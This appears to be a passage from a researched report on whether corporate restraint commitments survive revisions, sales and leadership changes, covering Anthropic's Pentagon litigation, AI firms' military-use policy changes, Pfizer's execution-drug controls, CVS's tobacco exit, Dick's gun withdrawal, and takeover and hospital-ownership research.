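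On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

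Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

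Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else, but she objected to everything it did beyond that. If the Washington ruling stands, a company that insists on limits can lose both the contract and its place in other contractors' military work. Those contractors would have their own reason to avoid suppliers with such limits.

### When a revision is learning and when it is erosion

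Some revisions are sensible. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 updates to its rules between February 2021 and October 2026, and rules for a new technology should change with experience. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to permit uses that fitted the agency's mission. The safeguards were presumably never meant to block that work, so the company could allow it without giving up their purpose.

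A reader can test a revision by thinking of a specific job that the old wording prohibited and the new wording allows, then checking whether the company mentioned that kind of job when it made the change and whether its stated reason covers it. If the reason covers only a small part of what the new wording permits, the rest is erosion, even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI's old policy ruled out a contract to plan an army's supply convoys, and the 2024 version arguably did not. The company didn't mention such work, and its DARPA example covers only cybersecurity, which a one-line exception would have allowed. The change counts as erosion because it loosened the policy more than that example required. Google's 2025 revision does too, for a similar reason, since its old list already permitted the cyber defence that Hassabis cited.

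Meta's exception does better on this test because the company named the customers and said openly that the work would be for national security. Meta cited no new evidence about the risks of military use, so it had changed its mind rather than learned something, but people could argue with the decision because it was public. The test is harder to apply to the restrictions Anthropic gave up in its negotiations with the Pentagon, because Amodei's public statement defended the two that remained and did not list the others.

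A company can give a reason broad enough to justify any change to its rules, so it helps to look at several revisions together. A company that is learning from experience should sometimes find that its rules were too loose, so a long series of changes that all favour sales is suspicious. OpenAI's record is mixed. It deleted its military ban in 2024 but later added the approval requirement for law enforcement.

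### Drift that nobody records

Palazzolo observed in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that OpenAI's deletion mostly went unnoticed until The Intercept found it. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* then published screenshots of the two versions. OpenAI's changelog would not have helped readers much in spotting the deletion, since it still describes the update of 10 January 2024 as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

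Outsiders can prove a deletion like this only by comparing the new page with a saved copy of the old one. Journalists do that for OpenAI and Google, but probably not for a small drone maker. The known cases therefore understate how often companies weaken their restrictions, and they overrepresent famous companies.

These cases also overrepresent deletions. When a company reinterprets a word or grants an exception in a private contract, its public policy stays the same, so archived copies show no change. Biddle got the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts only because The Intercept sued for them. Much of the detail about Anthropic's military terms became public through its own lawsuits. If Anthropic had given in that February, the public might never have learned how many restrictions it had already agreed to drop.

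## When has restraint survived a sale or a new chief executive?

After Pfizer bought Hospira, it tightened Hospira's ban on using its drugs in executions. The pharmacy chain CVS was still refusing to sell cigarettes three years after the chief executive who removed them retired. Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling military-style rifles in 2018, changed its chief executive in 2021 and now sells no guns. CVS and Dick's lost sales immediately, whereas Monsanto gave up little when it promised not to sell sterile seed. But the Pfizer, CVS and Dick's cases were chosen because the restraint survived, so they cannot show how common survival is.

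### Why going back can cost more than carrying on

A promise can survive a new chief executive who doesn't believe in it, if the company changed enough under the one who made it that going back would be expensive. Suppose a retailer gives up a product that earns $4 million a year and fills the space with goods that earn $3 million. A successor who cares only about profit would never have dropped the product, and would gain $1 million a year by bringing it back. But if refitting the shops, retraining staff and finding suppliers costs $6 million, the company needs six years to recover the money, and longer if the return brings bad publicity.

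A large sacrifice doesn't always help restraint survive. A successor can't recover money the company has already lost, so only the cost of restarting and the business that a reversal would put at risk should affect the decision. A promise may also survive simply because the product would have earned little.

### Hospira leaves the market for an execution drug

Hospira was the only American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used in executions, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). It had stopped making the drug and planned to resume in early 2011 at a plant in Liscate, Italy. The Italian authorities would not allow exports that might end up in an execution. In a press release quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011), Hospira said Italy wanted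 it to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user". Hospira replied that it could not keep the drug away from prisons. It also had no American plant able to make thiopental, and on 21 January 2011 it left the market.

Hospira's decision to stop making sodium thiopental went further than campaigners had asked. Hands Off Cain, an Italian group that opposes the death penalty, would have settled for sales contracts that limited the drug to medical use, and said in *Excellent decision by Hospira to cease production of sodium thiopental* (2011) that the outcome "far exceeds our expectations". Hospira had less to lose than its position as sole manufacturer suggests. Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reported that thiopental was an older drug and that doctors had switched to other anaesthetics during the shortage. Prisons were also turning to other drugs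 or suppliers. Oklahoma had used pentobarbital in an execution the month before, and Arizona and Nebraska had found thiopental abroad.

Hospira's 2011 exit was barely a commitment to restraint, since the company would have kept selling to hospitals if Italy had let it. Pfizer inherited a different commitment. By the time Pfizer bought Hospira for $15.23 billion in 2015, Hospira had prohibited the use of its drugs in executions, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*.

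### Why Pfizer tightened the restriction

The purchase gave Pfizer several drugs that prisons could use in executions (Dyer, 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*). On 13 May 2016 Pfizer announced controls on seven products, including potassium chloride, propofol and midazolam. Its position statement (2016) limited sales to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care, and Pfizer promised to monitor distribution. ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls* described this as a tightening of existing restrictions.

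Pfizer's stated reason was that it makes drugs "to enhance and save the lives of the patients we serve". Its commercial interest also favored restraint. States need the same small quantities whoever owns the factory, so execution sales are worth about as much to a large company as to a small one. But a reputation as the executioner's supplier does more harm to a company with more business elsewhere, and Pfizer was the world's second-largest drugmaker by revenue. A loss equal to a thousandth of what it had paid for Hospira would have been about $15 million, probably more than all the states together spent on execution drugs in a year.

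Pfizer also stood out. More than 20 American and European drugmakers had already blocked sales for executions, and GBH (2016) quoted the New York Times' description of Pfizer as the "last remaining open-market source of drugs used in executions". Campaigners could therefore concentrate on one company. Once Pfizer acted, all 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition, by Dyer's count, whereas Smith & Wesson had signed its agreement alone.

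A larger buyer will not always be stricter. Pfizer's customers were mostly hospitals and patients, and the sales it gave up were tiny. If Brandt, the hypothetical defence company, bought Larkfield, keeping Larkfield's promise never to build armed drones might mean giving up large sales, because Brandt's existing customers are armies that want such drones.

For the same reason, reversing the restriction would not have been profitable for Pfizer. To bring back thiopental, the company would have needed a new plant or Italy's consent, for a drug that few doctors still wanted. Lifting the ban on the other drugs would have been easy, since Pfizer still made them for hospitals and needed only to change its terms with distributors, but it had very little to gain. The restriction lasted mainly because it cost little to keep, and the cost of restarting production mattered only for thiopental.

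Pfizer found the restriction harder to enforce than to keep. It updated its statement in February 2017, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*. That November, Nebraska gave notice that it would execute Jose Sandoval with four drugs. Pfizer and Hospira made three of them, all covered by Pfizer's policy. The state would not reveal where it had bought the drugs. Pfizer demanded their return, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). Pfizer can cut off a distributor that breaks its terms, but it must first identify that distributor.

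Hospira had avoided this problem with thiopental by not making the drug, but that left hospitals without it too. Manufacturing Chemist's *Hospira to pull out of sodium thiopental market* (2011) noted concern among doctors and anaesthetists. Pfizer's controls kept its drugs available to patients but did not prevent all leakage.

### CVS rebuilds its business around health

CVS Caremark announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, which brought in about $2 billion a year. It had cleared tobacco from its shelves by 3 September, almost a month early, and renamed itself CVS Health the same day, according to *CVS stakes its claim in the healthcare market with new name change* (Lorenzetti, 2014).

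Larry Merlo, the chief executive who ended tobacco sales at CVS, retired in February 2021, and Karen Lynch took over. In 2024 CVS Health's *Ten years ago, we left tobacco behind* still described the company as "the only national chain drug-retailer that does not sell tobacco products". David Joyner replaced Lynch that October. CVS is not known to have restated the policy since, but there is no sign that it has resumed sales. CVS is a better test of succession than Dick's because Merlo actually left.

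CVS could have restocked tobacco within days. POZ's *CVS Stops Selling Tobacco* (2014) reported that it had filled the shelves with products for quitting smoking, which staff could have swapped out again. The commercial changes were much larger. Fortune (2015) described the tobacco decision as part of an effort to become a bigger healthcare company, which included buying Omnicare, a pharmacy business, for $10.4 billion. CVS also planned to run 1,500 health clinics by 2017, and POZ suggested that giving up tobacco might make it more attractive to clinic partners. The company later bought Aetna, a health insurer. Because insurers pay for some of the illness that smoking causes, selling cigarettes to Aetna members would have added to CVS's own costs.

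CVS also looked for a way to profit from the ban. It already owned Caremark, one of the largest pharmacy benefit managers (middlemen between insurers and pharmacies). Kastrenakes (2014), in *CVS reportedly wants to punish other pharmacies that still sell tobacco*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that CVS planned to use Caremark to penalize pharmacies that sold tobacco and recover some of the lost $2 billion. If CVS carried out the plan, it could hardly have gone back to selling cigarettes without giving up the penalty.

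Walgreens and Rite Aid did not follow CVS in dropping tobacco, though they raised their minimum age for buying it to 21 under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration, as Wahba (2019) reported in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* Rivals' refusal to follow hurt CVS less than it had hurt Smith & Wesson, because smokers could buy cigarettes elsewhere and still fill their prescriptions at CVS. It also helped CVS keep advertising itself as the only national chain without tobacco.

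Resuming cigarette sales would have required little new spending, and CVS might have won back part of the $2 billion in sales it had given up, though the profit on those sales was smaller. But a reversal could have damaged the company's name, its relations with insurers and clinic partners, and the value of years of publicity. That publicity included a $50 million anti-smoking campaign, described in *CVS to Pour $50 Million Into New Anti-Smoking Efforts* (Wahba, 2016). The campaign money was spent whatever happened next, but CVS could still lose the reputation it had helped to buy. CVS Health also claimed in 2019 that its decision to stop selling cigarettes had led to 100 million fewer packs being sold in the first year. Jeff Stier of the National Center for Public Policy Research, quoted in Fortune, doubted that many smokers had quit, since CVS had sold only a small share of the country's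 cigarettes. Even if Stier was right, CVS could not have resumed sales without abandoning a claim it had made for years.

Selling cigarettes again would probably have lost CVS money, though nobody has published figures that would settle it. Merlo's successors took over a company where cigarettes no longer fitted, largely because of what CVS had bought and built since 2014. Some of that would have happened anyway, because CVS was already moving into healthcare when it dropped tobacco. The strategy therefore supported the promise at least as much as it was shaped by it.

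### Dick's Sporting Goods gives up guns

Ed Stack, then chief executive of Dick's, wrote in a memoir quoted by Fortune (2019) that the company was one of the four biggest gun sellers in the United States. Dick's had already tried a narrower restriction after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. It stopped selling military-style rifles in Dick's-branded stores, but its Field & Stream chain had no such ban (The Alligator, 2018).

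On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, Edward Stack, the chief executive of Dick's Sporting Goods, ended sales of assault-style rifles in all the company's stores. He also raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 (Jenkins, 2018, *Dick's Sporting Goods Won't Sell Assault-Style Rifles*).

Dick's destroyed its remaining rifles instead of selling them to a competitor, Fortune (2019) reported. Stack valued them at $5 million in a CBS interview cited in The Western Journal's *Dick's Sporting Goods Announces It Will Remove Guns and Hunting Products*. Destroying the rifles was a strong public gesture, but it did little to bind a successor, who could have ordered more from any willing manufacturer.

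Lost suppliers, staff and customers were harder to replace. Hogue, which makes gun accessories, stopped supplying Dick's (American Rifleman's *Hogue Inc. Removes Dick's Sporting Goods as Authorized Dealer*). Another National Rifle Association magazine reported that 62 employees had quit over the policy (America's 1st Freedom's *With Revenue Falling, Dick’s Sporting Goods to Remove Hunting Guns*). The association was campaigning against Dick's, so it had good reason to play up the damage. But in August 2019 Stack himself described "continued deterioration" in the hunting and firearms business (quoted in Morris (2019), *‘We’ll Let You Know’*).

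In late 2018, Dick's replaced all hunting gear in ten stores with other products, and those stores had strong sales and profit margins in the following quarter. It chose 125 more stores for 2019, according to Butler Eagle's *Dick's to halt rifle sales at 125 stores*. By March 2020, it planned to remove guns and hunting supplies from 440 stores that year and keep them in fewer than 100 of about 720, TribLive reported. By then, Stack was explaining the decision by saying that hunting supplies had some of the lowest margins in the store.

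Dick's picked the 125 stores because hunting gear sold badly there, so their results don't show that guns were a poor use of space everywhere. Robin Driver of FashionNetwork reported that comparable sales across the company rose 3.7% in fiscal 2019, which Stack called the strongest annual gain since 2012, but net income fell from $319.9 million to $297.5 million.

Lauren Hobart, president of Dick's Sporting Goods since 2017, became chief executive in February 2021. A year later the company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* still listed guns among the goods sold in some stores. The company told investors that in late 2022 it decided to leave the Field & Stream brand, closed 12 of the brand's last 17 stores for conversion and took a $30.1 million charge. It sold the brand in 2024, according to Retail Dive. By March 2026, the company's *Form 10-K* (2026) described firearms and ammunition as "no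 longer sold in any of our stores". The ban on military-style rifles still stands, now as part of a much wider withdrawal from gun sales.

By the time Hobart took over, reversing the policy would not have been profitable in most stores. Dick's would have had to rebuild a department, find suppliers and win back hostile customers, only to replace goods that were apparently earning more. The stores that still had gun counters are a better test, because there Hobart needed only to order the rifles, and Smith & Wesson's rifle business had shown that demand existed. There is no sign that Dick's brought them back even in those stores, so the cost of rebuilding cannot fully explain why the policy lasted.

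Stack's continued power is probably a large part of the explanation. Stack became executive chairman in 2021 and still oversees merchandising, which decides what the stores sell. Together with relatives and family trusts, Stack also controls a majority of the shareholder votes. In August 2026 Stack was still explaining the company's quarterly results, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2026) reported in *Dick's net sales increase 53% year-over-year in Q2*. Stack is the founder's son, so the family may also have shaped the company's culture, but its votes alone would have let it stop Hobart from bringing the rifles back.

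## What do mergers and takeovers do to promises made by earlier owners?

A buyer who plans to break a company's promises can often pay more for the company than one who plans to keep them. Economists have argued since 1988 that some takeovers make money this way, at the expense of workers and others who trusted the old managers. Later studies partly support this. Buyers in hostile takeovers took surplus money out of pension funds more often than other buyers did, but most left it alone, and the surplus explains little of what they paid. Hospitals that switched between Catholic and secular ownership provide the clearest evidence that a new owner can change what a company refuses to do.

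### How a buyer can profit from a broken promise

Companies depend on many promises that they never write down. A young worker accepts low pay, expecting to earn more later, and a supplier builds a plant that suits only one customer. Economists call these promises implicit contracts because people rely on them but could not enforce them in court. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that shareholders benefit from these contracts, so they choose managers who will honour them. A chief executive who has spent 20 or 30 years at a company, or who grew up in the family that owns it, is likely to feel bound to the people who work there. Shareholders also make such managers hard to remove, because nobody would trust a manager whom shareholders could dismiss as soon as keeping a promise became expensive.

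Some promises become expensive to keep. A worker who was underpaid at 25 in return for higher pay later may earn more at 55 than the work brings in. Shareholders would gain from breaking the promise, but their managers refuse. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys the shares against the managers' wishes, usually at a premium over the market price, and can then replace the managers and break the promise. If that happens, part of the premium comes out of what workers and suppliers were promised, and a higher share price does not prove that the company has become more efficient.

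A small saving on wages can pay for a large takeover premium. Shleifer and Summers imagined a company that sells $100 of goods a year and spends $70 on wages and $20 on materials, leaving $10 in profit. Investors who want a 10% return value it at $100. If managers start overpaying the workers by 5%, profit falls by $3.50 a year and the company loses $35 of its value, which a new owner can recover by cutting pay.

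Shleifer and Summers's main real example was Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA, for which he paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million. Pilots and machinists then accepted pay cuts, and newcomers on about half the pay replaced many of the flight attendants. Shleifer and Summers put the savings at $200 million a year and valued them at $800 million. After subtracting $200 million for the shares and profit share the workers received in return, they concluded that the workers had lost one and a half times the premium. But this assumes the old wages would otherwise have lasted indefinitely, which is doubtful at an airline that was losing money. Shleifer and Summers also admitted that TWA did not fit their theory well, because its managers had bad relations with the unions and fought the takeover to keep their own jobs.

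### Why the old managers kept their word

In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Bengt Holmström did not see why shareholders would need a raider. If they can choose their managers, they can also replace them when a promise becomes too expensive, without sharing the gain with a bidder. He thought it more likely that managers are generous to workers because it makes their own lives easier, and that scattered shareholders find it hard to stop them. Managers who have given in to workers before can't suddenly bargain hard, he argued, but a raider arrives with a reputation for toughness. In another comment, Oliver Williamson argued that managers in protected industries had made concessions to their unions to avoid conflict, and that wage cuts followed when competition arrived.

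Companies also practise restraint for different reasons. A chief executive may refuse to make weapons out of conviction, or because the engineers would otherwise resign. A new owner may not share the conviction and may be more willing to lose the engineers. A sale can therefore put a commitment to restraint at risk even if Shleifer and Summers were wrong about why managers keep their word.

New owners may also damage their reputation less by breaking a promise that they didn't make. *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?* (Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark, 1992) attributes this argument to Neumark and Sharpe (1992), who thought it especially likely to hold when a raider soon sells the company on. Raiders often did sell. In a sample of hostile takeovers from the 1980s, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that raiders, management buyout teams and investment companies controlled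 only 20% of the assets after two to three years. They often sold to corporations that ran similar businesses, so the eventual owner could be a company that had neither made the old promises nor broken them.

In one respect, restraint commitments are easier to break than promises to workers and suppliers. A supplier cheated by the new owner can refuse to invest again, and Shleifer and Summers worried that workers and suppliers elsewhere would become more cautious too. But someone who merely approved of a company's refusal to build armed drones has no similar way to respond. Engineers who took their jobs because of that refusal can quit, so the new owner's main risk may be losing staff.

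Shleifer and Summers meant their theory for hostile takeovers, because honest managers would resist a buyer who planned to break the promises they had made. They cited research on several hundred acquisitions of small Michigan companies, probably all friendly, which found that wages and employment rose after the sale. But a friendly sale protects a promise only if the seller cares about it. Tomkins, for example, sold Smith & Wesson willingly and did not ask the buyer to keep the gun-safety terms.

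### Why the highest bidder may be the one who will drop the promise

A promise that costs a company's owner money also affects who buys the company. Suppose a company is worth $100 million with its restraint commitment and $120 million without it. A bidder who will keep the commitment can pay at most $100 million. A bidder who will drop it can pay up to $120 million minus the expected penalty, which is the cost of any punishment, such as a lawsuit, a boycott or the loss of key staff, multiplied by its probability. If the expected penalty is $8 million, this bidder can offer up to $112 million and outbid the first. The bidder who will keep the commitment wins only if the expected penalty exceeds $20 million or the seller accepts less money.

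A promise that people seldom enforce needs a very large penalty to survive such an auction. If there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will punish the new owner, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million to protect the promise.

Competitive bidding favors buyers who are willing to drop an earlier owner's commitment, because they can outbid the others. Suppose each potential buyer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to drop it. If five of them bid, there is a 41% chance that at least one is willing, and with ten bidders the chance is 65%. The commitment can therefore fail even in an industry where most companies would have kept it.

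Competition between bidders also affects who gains from dropping the commitment. If only one bidder is willing to drop it, that bidder need pay only slightly more than $100 million and keeps most of the gain. If two are willing, they push the price up towards $112 million, and the gain goes to the old shareholders. Many bidders can break promises, because doing so takes little skill. Shleifer and Summers used similar reasoning to explain why a target's shareholders collect most of the gains from takeovers.

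Sellers who care about the commitment could refuse the higher bid, which would cost them up to $12 million in this example. But Hart and Zingales's *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016) argued that a company may be unable to keep serving its shareholders' wider concerns if nothing restrains takeovers, and that public companies may behave less ethically over time. ProMarket's *Where Friedman Was Wrong* explains that this conclusion depends on how shareholders reason. Someone who owns 0.01% of a company and judges actions only by their consequences may see no point in refusing, because the sale will go ahead anyway. If every shareholder instead followed a rule they would want everyone to follow, they could all refuse and the commitment would survive. A controlling owner doesn't face this problem. The Stack family, for example, has enough votes to block a sale of Dick's Sporting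 Goods by itself.

The selection effect is weaker when the restraint costs little or when bidders differ in other ways. Monsanto's pledge can hardly have affected what Bayer paid, since Monsanto had no sterile seed to sell. In the example above, a bidder who will keep the commitment but can save $25 million by combining two similar businesses can pay $125 million and outbid any rival whose only plan is to drop it. Bhagat and colleagues consider industry consolidation essential to understanding the gains from takeovers, so such savings may often decide who wins. The expected penalty also varies between buyers, and was probably higher for Pfizer when it bought Hospira than it would have been for a small drugmaker.

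### Pension funds after takeovers

Pension funds offer a fairly direct test of the breach-of-trust theory because researchers can see when a buyer takes money out of one. In the American plans at issue, a company promises a pension based on a worker's salary at retirement and saves for it on the assumption that salaries will rise. If it closes the plan early, it owes current workers only what they have earned at their present salaries. A fund might hold $120 million because its members will probably need that much when they retire, but owe them only $90 million if it closes today. In a reversion, the company closes the plan and keeps the other $30 million.

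Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990), in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*, examined 413 takeovers. Within two years, 15.1% of buyers in hostile takeovers had carried out a reversion, which means taking surplus assets out of a pension plan, compared with 8.4% of buyers in friendly ones. The reversions tended to occur in the type of plan where a company could take the most from its workers. Both results fit the theory that new owners use takeovers to break earlier owners' promises to workers.

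But about 85% of the hostile buyers did not take the surplus. When buyers did take it, it accounted for about 11% of the premium on average. Across all the hostile takeovers, that is less than 2% of the premiums, if the premiums were of similar size. Pontiff and colleagues concluded that reversions were too small to be the main source of takeover gains.

The difference between 15.1% and 8.4% may not be an effect of hostility either. Hostile bidders may have picked companies with unusually large surpluses, and some of those companies might have closed their plans even under the old managers. But if friendly takeovers were at least as common in the sample as hostile ones, a large minority of the buyers who broke promises had made friendly takeovers.

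### Wages and jobs after takeovers

Acquirers could gain much more from wages than from pension surpluses, but studies conflict on whether they do. Rosett (1990), in *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?*, matched union contracts to companies, found no statistically significant change in real wage growth after takeovers, and concluded that transfers from union members did not explain the premiums. Becker (1995), in *Union Rents as a Source of Takeover Gains among Target Shareholders*, studied nearly 300 large companies targeted for takeover between 1982 and 1986 and found that shareholders gained more if the company had a union. Becker inferred that the shareholders were recovering money from workers.

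Becker measured shareholders' returns, whereas Rosett measured pay. Investors may have expected wage cuts that never came. Buyers may also have saved money on benefits or by changing how people worked, and those savings would not appear in wage data.

Union wages are also a poor test of a theory about unwritten promises, because they are set by a contract that stays in force after a takeover. What happens to them depends heavily on how the deal is structured. Lie and Que (2019), in *Union Concessions following Asset Sales and Takeovers*, found no detectable change in union wage growth after takeovers but a significant decline after asset sales, where the buyer can generally reject the union's contract. They estimated that the seller's union employees together lost an average of almost $20 million per sale over three years, or 35% of the value of the transaction.

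Hostess Brands, the maker of Twinkies, closed its factories in November 2012 after failing to agree on concessions with a striking union. Two investment firms bought the Twinkies brand and had the cakes back in shops by July 2013, but only 20% to 25% of the jobs returned. None of the workers under the new owners had a union, and those who got their old jobs back took a 33% pay cut.

Companies with strong unions were more likely to sell assets, so these workers might have faced cuts even without a sale. But the contrast with takeovers suggests that buyers respond to which obligations the law lets them leave behind. A buyer of Larkfield, the hypothetical drone maker, would have the same reason to buy its assets rather than its shares.

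Gokhale and colleagues came closer to measuring an unwritten promise. Using a salary survey of employers in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh between 1980 and 1991, they looked for employers that paid unusually large premiums for seniority and also had unusually many senior staff. This combination may be a sign that the employer is repaying older workers for years of low pay. It declined after hostile takeovers, mostly because there were fewer senior staff. No similar change followed friendly mergers. Personnel officers at five of the companies confirmed that the new owners had concentrated on cutting middle management.

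This 1992 before-and-after comparison covered 121 employers, but only six had experienced a hostile takeover, so one or two unusual companies could have produced the result. In the version published three years later, Gokhale and colleagues (1995) again found that employers cut payments to long-serving workers after hostile takeovers, but found little evidence that bidders had chosen their targets for this reason. A buyer may therefore acquire a company for some other purpose and break its promises later, while looking for costs to cut. The people who relied on those promises then lose even though the selection effect plays no part.

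Other researchers report broader losses. According to Lie and Que, Li found in 2013 that takeovers reduced both employment and wages. Davis and colleagues found in 2014 that private equity buyouts, in which an investment fund buys a company, led to job losses at the company's existing workplaces, though the same companies also created jobs at new ones. The change in total employment therefore understates the loss to workers who had dealt with the previous owner.

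### Why company-wide ratings can miss a broken promise

Ratings are an even less precise measure of whether a company kept a particular promise, because they depend on what it discloses and how it behaves in general. Agencies score companies on their environmental record and on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning voluntary conduct beyond what the law requires. If the defence company Brandt bought Larkfield and broke the promise by arming its drones, Brandt could still raise its score that year by publishing better emissions data and adopting a new factory safety policy.

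A score can also fall just because a company discloses less. A private equity fund that takes a company off the stock market may stop publishing the reports that the agencies rely on. After a merger, the agencies may rate only the combined company, so a change in its score could come from either half. Gokhale and colleagues describe the same problem in research on jobs and pay, where it is hard to tell whether a change happened in the acquired business or its new parent. Researchers can avoid these problems by counting instances of the specific thing the company refused to do, both before and after the sale.

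### Hospitals that changed between Catholic and secular owners

Such a count is possible for American hospitals. Catholic hospitals follow directives from the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops that forbid sterilization, contraception, in vitro fertilization and abortion. A Catholic organization that takes over a secular hospital brings in these rules, which forbid services the hospital used to provide. A secular organization can drop them when it takes over a Catholic hospital.

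Hill, Slusky and Ginther (2017), in *Reproductive Health Care in Catholic-Owned Hospitals*, followed 1,002 hospitals in six states between 1998 and 2013. Of these, 37 gained or lost a Catholic affiliation at least once. The researchers concentrated on tubal ligation, a sterilization operation for women, because hospitals usually perform it on inpatients, whose records they had. They estimated this equation for each hospital in each year:

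procedures per bed = a + b × Catholic + hospital effect + year effect + error

"Catholic" equals 1 in years when the hospital had a Catholic affiliation and 0 otherwise. The hospital effect removes permanent differences between hospitals, such as location, and the year effect removes trends that affected all of them, so *b* measures the change within a hospital when its affiliation changed. Catholic affiliation reduced the rate by an estimated 0.141 tubal ligations per bed per year, about 31% of the secular hospitals' average of 0.456. The rate of Caesarean sections, which the directives allow, did not change significantly, so the drop was probably not due to maternity wards becoming less busy.

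A simple comparison between hospitals would have exaggerated the effect of Catholic ownership. Catholic hospitals in the sample performed 58% fewer tubal ligations per bed than secular ones. Ohio State University's *Tubal ligation half as likely for moms who deliver at Catholic hospitals* reports a similar gap in research on 17,098 births. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the hospitals and their patients that were unrelated to ownership. It may also reflect weaker compliance at hospitals that had only recently become Catholic.

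Compliance was incomplete. At the 17 hospitals that switched once and became Catholic, the average rate fell only from 0.491 to 0.393 operations per bed. Hill and colleagues counted a hospital as Catholic even if only its parent network was, so some hospitals may not have applied the directives in full. They also cite interviews in which obstetricians admitted to disregarding hospital rules when they believed a patient was in danger. A new owner can announce a restraint immediately, but staff who don't share the owner's reasons may not fully comply with it.

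The sample of 37 hospitals is small, and their owners did not change at random. Two of the 17 were already performing fewer tubal ligations each year before they became Catholic, but leaving them out did not alter the result. About a fifth of the effect may have appeared in the year before the change, although that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. If a woman's hospital became Catholic after her first delivery, she was also 50% more likely to choose a non-Catholic one for her next. Some women therefore had the operation elsewhere, so the 31% is a better measure of what hospitals did than of whether women got the operation.

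A Catholic owner is also unusually well equipped to impose restraint because it has a written rule, a religious reason to follow it, and local bishops who enforce it. Few companies that renounce a product have anything comparable, so the hospital results are better evidence that ownership matters than evidence of how firmly an ordinary company would keep its promises.

The 13 hospitals that switched once and stopped being Catholic are the closest match to the case of a buyer who inherits a restraint and can drop it. Their average rate rose from 0.237 to 0.429 tubal ligations per bed. Some of this rise may reflect a fall in their average size from 386 beds to 263, since a hospital that keeps the same patients with fewer beds will show a higher rate for every procedure. Their caesarean sections per bed also rose by a third. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and years, Hill and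 colleagues found a smaller response among hospitals that left Catholic ownership than among those that entered it. They suggest that some religious sellers had written the restrictions into the sale, so the new owners could not lift them.

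## How much depends on who the chief executive is?

Who runs a company affects its CSR scores, but estimates of the leader's share of the variation range from 7% to 59%, and the higher ones probably include changes that boards wanted anyway. A new leader can also get blamed for a retreat that began earlier. Under a new chief executive, the oil company BP abandoned its promise to cut output, but the predecessor who made the promise had already reduced the planned cut by more than a third.

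### How researchers separate the leader from the company

CSR scores differ between companies and change from year to year. To find out how much of this variation comes from chief executives, researchers treat each annual score as a sum:

CSR score = year effect + industry effect + company effect + chief executive effect + error

The year and company effects work like the year and hospital effects in the study of Catholic hospitals. The industry effect captures lasting differences between industries, such as oil production and software. The chief executive's share is the extra variation researchers can explain when they also know who was in charge.

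A leader's effect is hard to separate from the company's. If one person runs a company for the whole period, a high score could be due to either. In 2003 the economists Bertrand and Schoar dealt with this by following executives who had run at least two companies. If both companies score unusually well under the same person, that person probably contributed. The test is strict, because a leader who improved one company but not the other hardly counts. It also leaves out most leaders, and the few who run two large companies may not be typical.

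Researchers can instead compare successive leaders of the same company, but then the result depends on the baseline. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, give the example of a company whose three chief executives served equally long and had scores of 5, 10 and 12. The average is 9, so the middle leader scored 1 point above the average but 5 points above the predecessor. Wernicke and colleagues prefer the predecessor as the baseline, because it makes little sense to compare leaders with people who took over later. Their main method therefore replaces the fixed company effect with what each leader inherited: the company's previous score, its profitability and its spare resources.

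### Why the estimates differ so much

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019) gave the highest estimate in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributing 59% of the variation in CSR scores to the chief executive and 23% to the company. They used ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses as a sign of materialism, and found that companies with materialistic leaders had lower scores. Davidson (2016), summarizing an earlier version under the same title, reported that scores rose when a frugal chief executive replaced a materialistic one and fell after the reverse change. Materialism accounted for only about 15% of the leader's effect.

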